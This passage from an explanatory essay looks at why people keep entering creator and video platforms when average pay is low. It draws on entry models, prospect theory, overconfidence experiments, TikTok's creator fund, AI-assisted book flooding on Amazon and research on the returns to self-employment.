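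In the model, it is best to give test views as early as possible and to set the bar where passing is neither very rare nor nearly certain. A tiny chance of a huge reward does little to encourage effort if better work barely changes the chance. Yet lottery sales suggest that such rewards attract people. A platform that wants better work might therefore choose moderate, achievable rewards, while one that only wants more people to post might prefer rare, very large ones.

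Unlike heating, a published bounty would give beginners a rule they could check. They would not know their chance of meeting it unless the platform also published how many people did. The proposal is still a theory, and it assumes that nobody can fake viewers' responses. If people could, a cash bounty might attract fraud instead of better videos.

### Why creators talk about slot machines

People in the creator industry often use gambling terms. In a late 2025 Influence Weekly survey of 77 industry professionals, respondents repeatedly used phrases such as "lottery ticket" and "slot machine". One creator said she felt lucky that a single video had brought her 50,000 followers. Another remembered being "obsessed with figuring out how to go viral again".

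Glatt found similar feelings over several years of fieldwork, which included interviews with 30 creators in London whose audiences ranged from one subscriber to 2.2 million. An animation reviewer had a video reach a million views, but each later video did worse than the one before, which he found depressing. At an industry event, a speaker talked of "putting all my eggs into TikTok this year" and said the result would be either no eggs or a huge omelette.

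Creators also describe the uncertainty in other ways. Glatt (2022), in *Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility*, found that they variously saw YouTube's algorithm as a god, a mystery to solve or a hungry machine. De, Cotter and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*, interviewed 14 people who make TikTok videos telling viewers that the message was meant for them. Many had spiritual or religious beliefs, and they tended to think that chance helped decide who saw their work. One told viewers that she had left out hashtags, so if the video reached them, God probably wanted them to hear it. These creators make an unusual type of video, so their views may not be typical.

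These accounts are good evidence that posting can feel like gambling, but they are little help in estimating the odds. A creator with one hit in every ten videos and a creator with one in every 10,000 might both call posting a slot machine, because neither knows which video will succeed. People who have just had a surprising success or failure may also be more likely to talk about luck.

Creators can do more than slot-machine players to limit the effects of bad luck. Many of the creators Glatt met posted on several platforms and sought several sources of income, so that one change to an algorithm would not ruin them. Hannah Witton, who makes videos about sex education and disability, built a group of paying supporters on Patreon because that income did not depend on recommendations. She found that supporters could be more understanding when she needed a break.

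## What does extra entry do to average earnings?

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that hopeful entrants crowd risky professions until the people in them earn too little on average. His main example was the law. A shoemaker's apprentice was almost certain to learn his trade, but Smith put the odds against a law student ever making a living from the law at twenty to one or worse. For the law to pay as well on average as a safe trade, each successful lawyer would have to earn a normal income for himself and for each of the twenty who failed. If a safe trade paid £50 a year, he would have to earn 21 × £50 = £1,050. A lawyer who earned £500 would look rich, but the average for all 21 would be about £24.

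Smith gave no figures for lawyers' incomes, but he was sure that the lawyers and law students in any place together earned only a small part of what they spent each year. He thought people entered anyway because they wanted the reputation that comes with excelling at something difficult, and because they were overconfident about their abilities and their luck. Only the overconfidence is a mistake. Smith counted admiration as part of the reward, and in poetry and philosophy as "almost the whole" of it, so he would not have concluded from a poet's low income that she had misjudged her chances.

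Actors and opera singers earned a great deal in his time, partly, he believed, because the public looked down on performing for money, which kept talented people away. If the prejudice faded, he expected more competition and lower pay. Posting videos for money carries little stigma and costs little to start, so by his reasoning it should attract many people. How far average pay would then fall depends on how people judge their chances.

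### How many people enter?

Suppose a platform pays out 100 prizes of $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total, and everyone who posts has the same chance of getting one. Joining costs $500, and people keep joining as long as the chance seems worth the cost. If N people join, each has a 100/N chance of a prize and receives $10,000,000/N on average.

People who go by expected value will join until the average falls to $500:

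$10,000,000 / N = $500, so N = 20,000

Each of them has a 1-in-200 chance. Together they put in $10 million and receive $10 million, so as a group they break even. Anyone who joins after that adds to excess entry.

Now suppose that everyone weighs the odds according to the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, and thinks of the $500 as cash they could have instead. They join until the chance is worth the same to them as the cash:

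w(p) × 100,000^0.88 = 500^0.88

The weight w(p) must therefore be 0.005^0.88, or about 0.0094. The weighting formula gives that weight to a chance of about 1 in 2,040. With 100 prizes, entry stops at about 204,000 people, who receive $49 each on average.

If people feel the $500 as a certain loss, it counts 2.25 times as much. The weight then has to be 2.25 × 0.0094, or about 0.021, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 520. Entry stops at about 52,000 people, who receive about $190 on average.

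Other researchers have found weaker loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists estimates of 1.31, from 17 studies of gambles, and 1.73, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Lower values make the cost less of a deterrent, so more people enter:

| How people judge the offer | Entry stops near | Average receipts | Entrants' combined loss |
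|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 20,000 | $500 | None |
| 1992 formulas, cost felt as a loss (× 2.25) | 52,000 | $190 | $16 million |
| The same, × 1.73 | 81,000 | $123 | $31 million |
| The same, × 1.31 | 130,000 | $77 | $55 million |
| 1992 formulas, cost treated as cash they could have instead | 204,000 | $49 | $92 million |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast for any platform. Every row except the first applies the weighting formula to chances of less than 1%, where it is largely untested. Under the formula that Lockwood and colleagues fitted to Powerball sales, people underweight chances of this size, so if they valued every dollar equally, entry would stop at 7,000 and average earnings would be about $1,430. Whether overweighting causes excess entry therefore depends on how people treat chances of around 1 in 1,000.

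Overestimation is simpler to model. If everyone decides by expected value but believes the chance is twice its true value, entry stops at 40,000 and average earnings are $250. If everyone overestimates it twentyfold, as Ana does, entry stops at 400,000 and average earnings are $25.

### When does misjudgement lower the average?

The model assumes that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose instead that only 10,000 people give too much weight to the chance of a large payoff, while many others go by expected value and know what creators earn on average. The 10,000 join, and then others join until there are 20,000 creators and the average has fallen to $500, as before. The mistake changes who posts but not their average earnings. It would lower the average only if more than 20,000 people made it. The number of people who would ever consider posting also limits how far the average can fall.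 If there are only 40,000 of them, it cannot fall below $250, however badly they judge the odds.

When the total payout grows, average earnings stay the same unless few new people are willing to join. If advertisers spend more and the platform can pay 200 prizes, people who go by expected value join until there are 40,000 of them, and people who follow the 1992 formulas join until there are about 408,000. In each case people stop joining at the same odds as before, so the averages are still $500 and $49.

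Newcomers can also increase the total themselves by giving viewers more to watch. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, uses a formula in which revenue grows more slowly than the amount of content:

total revenue = viewers^a × items^(1 − a)

The value of a is between 0 and 1. If it is one-half and the number of viewers stays the same, four times as many items bring in twice the revenue, so the average item earns half as much. Chaimanowong assumes this relationship and does not estimate it from a platform's records. The reasoning is that viewers have limited time and find it harder to search through more content. If revenue grew in proportion to the number of items, extra entry would not lower the average.

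Unequal ability makes excess entry more harmful, because other people's mistakes can drive out the creators who are most likely to succeed. Suppose 2,000 skilled people each have five times an ordinary entrant's chance of a prize. If everyone goes by expected value, 10,000 ordinary people join them, and the ordinary entrants receive $500 on average while the skilled ones receive $2,500. But if the ordinary entrants follow the 1992 formulas and treat the cost as cash they could have instead, they keep joining until their chance is 1 in 2,040. A skilled person's chance is then about 1 in 408, worth $245, so she gives up if she goes by expected value.

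The result is different if the best 100 people always win. Weaker newcomers then earn nothing, which lowers the average without reducing the winners' earnings.

People who enjoy posting can also push average earnings below the participation cost. If everyone got $400 worth of pleasure from a year of posting, entry would stop at 100,000 people and average earnings would be $100, even though nobody had made a mistake. Low average earnings alone therefore don't show that people misjudged their chances.

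### Can viewers gain when creators lose?

Average earnings can fall while total welfare rises. When 204,000 people enter instead of 20,000, the extra 184,000 put in $92 million worth of money and time. The prize money doesn't change, so creators as a group are $92 million worse off. But viewers can choose from the work of 184,000 more people. If each extra creator adds at least $500 of value for viewers, advertisers and the platform, the gains cover the loss.

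That condition is hard to meet, because viewers gain only the improvement over what they would otherwise have watched. Suppose viewers would pay an extra 10 cents an hour to watch a new creator instead of their next choice. They would have to watch her for 5,000 hours to gain $500, and most videos on YouTube get only a few dozen views. But a few newcomers may be worth far more than $500 to viewers, and it may be impossible to identify them before they post. Whether heavy entry is wasteful overall depends on how much value those few create, which cannot be determined from earnings records.

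### Betting on one's own skill

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) tested whether people enter a market more readily when success depends on their own ability. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the experiment and describes its rules in detail.

In each round, a group of 12 to 16 people decided separately whether to enter a market. Anyone who stayed out kept $10. The market had room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants, and everyone knew the number. The successful entrants shared $50, with more going to those who ranked higher, and every other entrant lost $10. When there was room for four, for example, the top four gained $20, $15, $10 and $5. Once the market was full, the entrants' total profit was:

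$50 − $10 × (number of entrants − number of places)

With four places, nine entrants broke even as a group, and a tenth put them $10 in the red.

Rankings were random in 12 of the rounds. In the other 12, they depended on how well people did at puzzles or, in most sessions, a quiz on sports and current events. The same people played both versions, so their attitudes to risk should have affected both. Participants made all their decisions before they found out how they ranked, so they could not learn from their losses. In four of the eight sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people in advance that their earnings would depend on skill, which let those who thought they were good at the quiz choose to take part.

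The table gives the entrants' average total profit per round in both studies. Danková and Servátka's amounts are in New Zealand dollars.

| Study and type of session | Luck decided rank | Skill decided rank |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, invitation mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Danková and Servátka, ordinary invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 |
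| Danková and Servátka, invitation mentioned skill | $33.33 | $28.54 |

In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, each surplus entrant lowered entrants' combined earnings by $10. In ordinary sessions, about one more person entered per round when rank depended on skill than when it depended on luck. When the invitation had mentioned skill, nearly three more entered under skill-based ranking, and those entrants lost money as a group.

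Camerer and Lovallo call the likely mistake "reference group neglect." People who came because they were good at sports quizzes seem to have forgotten that the others had come for the same reason. A woman who starts a comedy channel because she is the funniest of her friends could make the same mistake, since the other people who start comedy channels are probably the funniest of their friends too.

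People might also have entered because they expected few others to do so. To check, Camerer and Lovallo asked participants to forecast the number of entrants in each round, then worked out what the average entrant would earn if the forecast was right. They concluded that overconfidence was the main cause. Many people correctly expected a crowded market and still thought they would do better than most other entrants.

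When luck decided the rankings, the entrants made a profit on average. More people could have joined before the group broke even, so there was no general rush to gamble. The experiment is therefore evidence about overestimating one's own ability, which is closer to Ana's mistake than to Ben's. It provides little evidence about how people weigh a chance of 1 in 1,000, because with four places and eight entrants, each person had an even chance of a place.

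### Did later experiments find the same?

Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka recruited 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand and found a much smaller effect. Across all sessions, the entrants' total profit was only about $3 lower when skill decided the rankings, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. They found weak evidence of an effect when they left out two sessions that were not directly comparable, and none in a second experiment in which people added up numbers.

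Mentioning skill in the invitation also reduced entry overall. The women who came in response entered less often than the women in the ordinary sessions. They did worse on the sports and current events quiz than the men who came, so their caution was sensible.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not hold when both sexes take part. But including women may not explain the difference, because the men in their study did not respond significantly more than the women when skill determined the rankings. Participants in New Zealand were also more cautious in general, since profits were higher than in the original study even when luck determined the rankings. With only 118 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

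The type of task may matter more. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered those that looked difficult. People seem to notice whether a task is easy for them and forget that it is just as easy for their competitors. On this evidence, a format that anyone can film on a phone should attract too many people, while one that requires years of animation training might attract too few.

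Grieco and Hogarth attribute excess entry to the preference for betting on familiar subjects that Heath and Tversky found, rather than to overconfidence, and report an experiment that supports this. They also found reference group neglect. If their explanation is right, telling potential entrants how they rank might not keep them out, because they were never mistaken about their ability.

Other experiments are closer to creator platforms because only the top performer wins. Fischbacher and Thöni (2008), in *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, found more entry than standard theory predicts for people who correctly anticipate each other's choices. The excess was larger in bigger groups. It had no significant link to individuals' attitudes to risk, which is a problem for any account in which entrants are simply people who like gambling.

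*Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets* provides the best laboratory support for the entry model. It compares winner-take-all games with ordinary entry games that offer the same expected payoff. Substantially more people entered the winner-take-all games, although risk-averse people should be less willing to enter them. The paper proposes an explanation based on the 1992 version of prospect theory. The experiments did not support three other possible reasons: overlooking competitors, feeling in control of a random outcome, and enjoying winning for its own sake. The paper also concludes that a genuine liking for competition is not the cause. But laboratory groups are far smaller than a platform's population, so a participant's chance of winning is much higher than a creator's.

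### Sharing a fixed fund

A fund that TikTok set up in 2020 is a real example of the entry model's fixed total. TikTok divided $200 million among creators in the United States according to their share of views. *After One-Click Video* cites a January 2022 report in which Hank Green, a well-known creator, said his pay fell from about 5 cents per thousand views to 2.5 cents as more people joined. TikTok closed the fund in December 2023.

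Suppose a fund pays out $1 million a month. If the creators in it get 20 billion views, it pays 5 cents per thousand, and if they get 40 billion, it pays 2.5 cents. A creator with 10 million views a month would then earn $250 instead of $500, but if her own views had also doubled, she would still earn $500. A creator's income therefore doesn't always fall when the rate per view does, but creators as a group gain nothing from the platform's growth, which was Green's complaint.

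Green's figures show a real change in pay, but they come from one person. They are consistent with a fixed fund being split among more creators, but do not show why more joined or whether the newcomers had misjudged what they would earn.

Unlike a fixed fund, advertising revenue can grow as creators join, but only if the newcomers increase total viewing instead of taking views from existing creators.

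### What happens when production becomes cheaper?

AI tools have greatly reduced the work needed to make some kinds of content. *After One-Click Video* describes the experience of a co-author who makes science videos professionally. His team used to need five days to make a five-minute video built mainly on animated graphics. By autumn 2026, it could make three to five in a day, or 20 if it skipped its usual checks and cared only about how the videos looked.

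In the entry model, cheaper production lowers average earnings even if everyone judges the odds perfectly. If the participation cost falls from $500 to $50, people who go by expected value join until there are 200,000 creators, who receive $50 on average. The result is almost the same when people follow the 1992 formulas and the cost is $500. Someone who saw only the number of creators and their average pay could not tell the two situations apart. A creator who still spent $500 making videos by hand would lose $450 on average, unless viewers preferred her work.

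People also run out of ideas, while software may not. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) assumes that each additional item costs a human creator more than the last, because good ideas become harder to find in a given time, while an additional AI-made item costs almost nothing. Under these assumptions, cheap production adds most to the kinds of content that people could make only slowly.

AI tools may also crowd some subjects more than others. In Chaimanowong's model, each creator can make one item by hand on the subject she knows, at a cost, or generate one for free on whatever subject the software tends to produce. Suppose half of viewers want cooking and half want woodworking, but everyone uses a tool that makes cooking videos 80% of the time. If a is one-half in the revenue formula above, a woodworking video earns twice as much as a cooking video, and total revenue is about 5% lower than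 if the videos were split evenly between the two subjects. A woodworker who films her own videos might therefore earn more than before, even as pay for cooking videos falls.

A large increase in easily made content can also make it harder for good newcomers to stand out, because recommendation feeds test new posts on viewers with limited time. If the number of posts grows tenfold and the number of test views stays the same, each post gets a tenth as many. In an example from *After One-Click Video*, the test passes 90% of good posts and 10% of mediocre ones. About a third of the posts that pass are good when 5% of new posts are good, but fewer than 1 in 200 are when only 0.05% of new posts are good. The paper also simulates three rounds of testing with a fixed number of test views. When new content grows tenfold and the number of good posts stays the same, only about 12% of the posts that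 reach the final round are good.

These results all follow from assumed numbers. The simulation also assumes that mediocre content is easy to produce in bulk and good content is scarce. That assumption would become less accurate if AI tools got better at making things people want to watch.

### Fiction on Amazon

The best measurements so far come from books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran each book's full text through AI-detection software and matched the results to daily sales. The software flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books. These books brought in 11% of the revenue, so the average one earned about half as much as the average book with no detected AI text.

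Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books with sales grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54%. This comparison exaggerates the change in the market because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. Every book in the first quarter was new, while many in the last quarter were years old and probably past their best sales. If the same number of books had come out every quarter and all had kept selling, the number with sales would still have grown 13-fold.

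Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only pre-orders and sales from roughly the first three months after release. Revenue per selling book rose for 2024 releases, but for 2025 releases it was below the 2023 level in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, the 2025 figure was below the 2023 level in seven of the eight. Weak AI-written books lowering the average therefore don't fully explain the decline.

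The evidence that AI caused this decline is suggestive. In fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre group where AI text appeared latest and was least common, revenue per book rose by 35% among books with no detected AI text. A general slump in reading would not explain this increase, but a fashion for fantasy might. About 63% of sampled books had no detected AI text, so much of the competition may have come from other human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They add that readers may have gained from lower prices and more choice, so the effect on total welfare is unclear.

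Revenue per book also differs from income per author. Someone who publishes three times as many books and earns half as much from each makes 50% more in total, before costs. Of 385 authors who kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first one, 287 increased their monthly output. The most successful pen name brought in $1.7 million from eight such books, before Amazon's commission. A writer who keeps to her old pace and earns less on each book earns less in total.

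Amazon has limited each account to three new books a day since 2023, according to *After One-Click Video*. This limit would not have restrained the most prolific authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, who published dozens of books, because it allows more than 1,000 a year.

The typical creator's income does not always fall when many more people join. Median Patreon income among creators who relied on YouTube barely changed between 2018 and 2024, even as the number of these creators in the sample grew almost sevenfold, so the number of supporters must have grown too. But because the sample leaves out the lowest earners, average earnings among everyone who tried could still have fallen sharply.

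## Is it a mistake to take part?

Low average earnings do not show that creators have made a mistake. They may enjoy posting, or they may have other reasons. For example, someone may be right to post for a year to find out whether she is any good at it, even though she will probably end up worse off. The table lists six reasons a person might post when the pay looks poor, and what researchers should find if each is the main one.

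| Reason for posting | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| She overestimates how often creators succeed | Her estimate for creators in general is too high, and accurate figures make her less keen |
| She is overconfident about her own ability | Her estimate for creators in general is accurate, but her forecast for herself is too high |
| She overweights odds that she knows | Her forecasts are accurate, but she reconsiders once she sees what the chance is worth |
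| She has a settled taste for long shots | Her forecasts are accurate, and neither explanation nor experience changes her choice |
| She enjoys the work | She would post for no money |
| She is trying it in order to learn | She spends little at first and stops if the results are poor |

Overestimating the odds or one's own ability is a mistake, and overweighting rare large payoffs may be one, but it isn't a mistake to like long shots, enjoy the work or try something to learn about it. Many people probably have several of these reasons, which makes the reasons hard to separate.

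### What a trial is worth

Trying out posting can be a reasonable decision even if most people who try it lose money. In a hypothetical case, a trial period costs $500. One person in 100 turns out to be able to earn $80,000 more as a creator than in other work, and everyone else stops. The average return is 0.01 × $80,000 = $800, which is $300 more than the trial costs. But if a researcher interviewed the participants afterwards, nearly all would report a loss, because 99 in 100 lost their $500.

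The trial is a good bet only because the 99 stop. If they continued for a second period at the same cost, they would spend another $49,500, and the 100 people together would lose $19,500. Economists call the freedom to stop or continue after seeing the results an option, and the amount it adds to the average return is its option value.

The trial also has to show who is talented. If the one talented person has a 50% chance of quitting after bad luck, the average return falls to $400, and the trial is no longer worth $500. This is a serious problem for creators, because even someone with a 1-in-100 chance of a hit on each post will usually have no hits in her first 20 posts.

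A person can overestimate her chances and still be right to try. The trial breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1 in 160. Someone who believes her chance is 1 in 50 when it is really 1 in 100 should still try if she learns the true figure. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the average return is only $80, and acting on the same belief loses her money on average.

### Do people who work for themselves earn less?

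Economists have long debated a similar puzzle about self-employment. Hamilton, in *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (2000), found that people who had been in business for ten years earned a median of 35% less than they would have in paid employment. Most entered and stayed in business despite lower starting earnings and slower earnings growth. Less able employees moving into self-employment could not explain the gap, so Hamilton concluded that people get substantial benefits from self-employment besides money.

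Other explanations also fit. Business owners may under-report their income or keep expecting next year to be better. A median also gives little information about the few who do extremely well.

In *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, Manso (2016) objects that comparing earnings at one point in time leaves out the option value of trying. Such a comparison counts the bad year of someone about to close her business, but not the wages she earns after returning to a job. Manso therefore used a survey that followed the same Americans for decades. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, the sample had 5,415 people, and almost 52% of their spells of self-employment lasted less than two years. People who had ever been self-employed earned slightly more over their lifetimes than those who never had. Fortune (2016) reports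 that those who quit within two years faced no penalty when they returned to a job, while those who lasted longer eventually earned 10 to 20% more than their peers.

These comparisons cannot show that trying self-employment raised anyone's income, since the people who tried it may have been more capable in ways the survey didn't measure. *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Dillon and Stanton, 2017) estimated the value of being able to try self-employment and return to paid work more directly, by fitting a model of career choices to records of nearly 7,000 American men. Of the men who tried self-employment, 40% returned to paid work within five years. In the model, the average 30-year-old who became self-employed would earn 6.6% less over his life, after tax, than in paid work if he could never switch back, but 0.8% more if he could switch back whenever he liked.

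The 0.8% leaves out the cost of starting, and even a modest cost could cancel it. But the estimate shows how much a comparison of yearly earnings can miss. Dillon and Stanton also cast doubt on enjoyment as a general explanation. In their model, only 15% of men get a positive benefit from self-employment apart from the money, and most would need substantial compensation to put up with it. But this measure of taste also reflects practical matters such as access to health insurance, and making videos may be more fun than running a small business.

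In some countries, quitting a business can mean lower wages afterward. SKEMA Business School's *Experimenting with a career as an entrepreneur can cost you money* describes a study of about 32,000 Belgians who had gone back to working for an employer after running a business. They earned 6% less on average than similar people who had never left. The gap was about 10% for those who had closed within one or two years, and there was no gap for those who had lasted five years or more. The researchers suspect that Belgian employers hold a failed business against an applicant more than American ones do, and Manso also warns that his results may not apply outside the United States.

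Even a small wage penalty can make a trial a bad bet. If each of the 99 people who stop posting lost $400 in future wages, the average cost would rise by $396, and the $300 average gain would become a loss of $96. Someone who posts in the evenings and keeps her job avoids most of this risk.

### A mistake or a taste for long shots?

In *Skewness seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2014) cite earlier research in which 97% of inventors failed to break even. They list a love of risk, overconfidence and pleasure in gambling among the possible reasons people take such risks. To narrow these down, they ran an experiment with 148 Canadian students and 131 French executives.

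Participants made sets of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, knowing the odds of both. The risky prizes had the same average and spread in all three versions but differed in how skewed they were. In the most skewed version, the first risky lottery paid $1.10 nine times in ten and $4.84 once in ten, while the safer one paid between $2.44 and $2.84. Some participants played for stakes 20 times as high.

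Both students and executives took more risk when the risky lottery was skewed towards a rare large prize. Overconfidence could not explain this, because skill had no effect on the outcome. Pleasure in gambling could not either, because both options were gambles. Åstebro and colleagues then estimated how much each group valued extra money and how they weighted the odds. They found no love of risk for its own sake. The choices came from two kinds of probability weighting, which the following formula can describe:

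w(p) = b × p^h / (b × p^h + (1 − p)^h)

When b and h are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If b is above 1, good outcomes get extra weight whether or not they are rare, which Åstebro and colleagues call optimism. If h is below 1, rare outcomes get extra weight whether they are good or bad, which they call likelihood insensitivity.

In their example, a person who earns 22 in a job could start a business that would bring in 50, 10 or 0, each with a one-third chance. The business is worth 20 on average, so someone who goes by expected value keeps the job. The business seems to be worth 24.6 with b at 1.5, 22.4 with h at 0.5 instead, and 27.4 with both. Either kind of weighting is enough to make her leave the job, and neither requires a chance anywhere near as small as 1 in 1,000.

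The smallest chance in the experiment was 1 in 10, so the results are better evidence of a general attraction to skewed payoffs than of any claim about stardom. They also do not show whether participants would have defended their choices. Executives showed less likelihood insensitivity than students, which might suggest that experience helps. But they also showed more optimism, mostly because they were older, so they were not better at judging lotteries in every respect.

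Repeated choices give a better idea of who is making a mistake. In *Skewness Seeking in a Dynamic Portfolio Choice Experiment*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues let people divide money between a safe asset, a risky one and a skewed bet that lost money on average. They found that 16% of participants never bought the bet, 29% learned not to, and 55% kept buying it. Those who learned not to buy it had probably been making a mistake that experience corrected. Those who kept buying it may have liked the bet, but some may just have been slow to learn.

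If people like Ben split the same way, explaining the average loss would change some minds and leave many others unchanged.

### Optimism about outcomes and overconfidence about oneself

In research on beliefs, optimism means thinking an outcome more likely because one wants it, even if one's own ability has no bearing on it. Åstebro and colleagues use the word differently. Overconfidence means thinking that one performs better than one does. A creator will expect too many viewers if she is optimistic and assumes the algorithm will promote her work, or if she is overconfident and thinks her jokes are funnier than they are.

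Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, separated optimism from overconfidence in an experiment with 125 people. In the simplest case, participants saw a jar with one white and one black ball and stated the chance of drawing white, earning more for accurate answers. In another round, drawing white also paid a bonus. The bonus did not change the odds, so anyone who gave a higher figure in that round was being optimistic.

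A third round had no bonus, but a correct answer to a puzzle added a second white ball to the jar. Participants did not find out whether they had answered correctly. Heger and Papageorge counted people as overconfident if they gave a higher chance of white than they had given before for the same mix of balls. The last round included both the puzzle and the bonus. A creator is in a similar position because her work affects her chance of an outcome she badly wants.

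More optimistic people also tended to be more overconfident, and both biases helped explain their answers in the combined round. Researchers who looked only at that round and attributed everything to overconfidence would have misclassified about 30% of the observations. This is a reason for caution about the market-entry experiments, which assumed the two biases were unrelated when comparing skill with luck.

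Showing a creator how her videos compare with other beginners' might correct her overconfidence, but it would do less for someone who already knows she is average and expects to be lucky.

Reasonable uncertainty can look like overconfidence in this experiment. The chance of white is 50% if a participant's puzzle answer is wrong and about 67% if it is right, so a participant who is 50% sure of her answer should put the chance at about 58%. She then looks overconfident if her answer was wrong and underconfident if it was right. These errors should roughly cancel out across many people, and Heger and Papageorge got similar main results with a more standard measure. But we can learn very little from one person's answer.

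### How most people can reasonably think they are above average

Uncertainty can make a whole population look overconfident. In *What Shapes Young Elite Athletes' Perception of Chances*, Jung, Schmidt and Torgler (2012) cite a 1977 survey in which 94% of university professors said they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Benoît and Dubra proved in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that such results need not indicate bias, although psychologists often treat them as proof of it.

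Suppose 1,000 new creators each post a first video. All 500 in the better half get an encouraging response, but so do 400 of the others. Of these 900, 56% are in the better half, so each should conclude that she is probably above average. The other 100 know that they are not. In a survey, 90% of the creators would rate themselves in the top half, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

Such beliefs still have a limit. If people start with accurate information about the group and reason correctly, the average of their stated chances has to match the share who succeed. So if a share x of people each think they have at least a chance q of being in the top share y, their beliefs can all be reasonable only if:

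x × q ≤ y

In the example, 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5, which just meets the limit. The professors could also meet it if they thought they were only slightly more likely than not to be in the top half. If 94% of them were 90% sure of it, the product would be 0.85, which is above the limit, so some of them would have to be wrong.

New business owners seem to overestimate their chance of success. Heger and Papageorge cite a 1988 study in which 80% of them put that chance at 70% or more, although about two-thirds of new businesses fail within a few years. The owners' average estimate was therefore at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, compared with an actual success rate of about a third. The comparison is rough because some owners close a business to take a better job and would not call that failure.

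The same limit applies to Ana's belief that she has a 1-in-50 chance of earning $100,000. If 1 beginner in 1,000 earns that much, up to 5% of beginners could reasonably hold the same belief, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Someone who knew nothing else about Ana could not be sure she was mistaken. But if half of all beginners believed it, most of them would have to be mistaken.

### Forecasts and results

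Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing people's forecasts with what later happens. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, did this with nearly 1,000 small firms in Utah over 13 months. Owners who received no special help overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, which would compound to 80% over a year. Among firms at least seven years old, the median overestimate was still 4%. Yang and colleagues found that the kind of reasonable uncertainty Benoît and Dubra describe could not explain the error.

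The owners had plenty of chances to learn, but the median owner remembered making no forecast errors. Reminding a random group of their past errors every month did not help, because they began to blame the errors on outside causes. Owners who put more effort into testing their ideas about the business became less prone to overestimate. The study took place during the pandemic in an unusually optimistic state, so the size of the error may differ in other times and places.

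Yang and colleagues also report that the median owner expected another hour of work to bring in $3 more than her time was worth. After correcting her forecasts for overestimation, they estimated that the hour lost her about $70. Running the business could still have been a good decision, even though she worked too many hours. A creator could make the same error by posting every day when one video a week would have taught her as much.

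Professional sport is closer to creator platforms, because many people try and few succeed. Jung and colleagues surveyed 1,593 players aged 10 to 23 at the youth academies of German football clubs, where only about 5% will turn professional. The players rated their chances at 2.7 on average, close to "rather good", on a scale from 0 (very bad) to 4 (very good). Coaches dropped about a third of each team every season, but the players' ratings stayed high through the teenage years and fell only among the oldest.

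Jung and colleagues treat this as overconfidence, and they may be right, but they asked for chances to be described in words rather than given as probabilities. A boy with a 5% chance of turning professional might call his prospects rather good because they are far better than those of almost anyone he went to primary school with. People can also be sensible about long odds in sport. Grabmeier (2025), in *Will my kid be a pro athlete?*, reports that most parents have realistic expectations of their children's sporting future, though a substantial minority do not.

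No study appears to have compared what creators expected to earn with what they later earned. Such a comparison would be more direct evidence of whether they are mistaken than studies of lotteries, football or small firms. Solheim and Wang (2026) have registered the closest trial, *Beliefs about Pay*, in which they will ask people to predict the pay for particular brand deals and compare the answers with the true amounts. They plan to recruit 50 people who have done such work and 50 who have hired for it. The trial runs until 2028 and has no results yet. It will test whether people know the going rate for a deal, but not whether they know how likely a beginner is to be offered one.

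Good data on creators' behaviour do not settle whether taking part is a mistake. Smith (2024), in *Influencer Dynamics*, used the post histories of 1,369 influencers to estimate how much effort their posts cost them. He estimates that an influencer with 10,000 followers earns about $145 for a sponsored post and does best by making one every four weeks, along with two or three ordinary posts a week. That comes to roughly $1,900 a year for more than 140 posts. This could be a sensible investment in a larger audience or a poor use of time. The model cannot be used to tell which, because it assumes that influencers choose what is best for them and works out their costs from that assumption.

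YPulse (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 13 to 24 are trying to become online celebrities and that pay is the biggest attraction, which suggests that enjoyment does not fully explain why people take part. However, surveys of ambition do not measure how likely people think they are to succeed.

A simple, direct test of whether new creators overestimate their chances would be to ask 1,000 people, in the week of their first post, how likely they are to earn $10,000 within two years, and then record what each of them earned from every source. Researchers would have to include people who stopped posting. If the average answer was 5%, about 50 people should reach $10,000. If only 10 did, the group overestimated its chances fivefold, unless something unforeseen hurt all creators at once.

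### Who bears the cost?

The same chance of success can be a good bet for one person and a bad one for another. The table uses the $80,000 gain from the earlier example and varies only the assumed cost of finding out.

| Who is trying | Cost of the trial | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who uses a few spare evenings | $50 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Someone who gives up $500 in equipment and paid work | $500 | 1 in 160 |
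| The same person, if she also buys a $1,500 course | $2,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Someone who borrows $5,000 and repays $6,000 | $6,000 | 1 in 13 |
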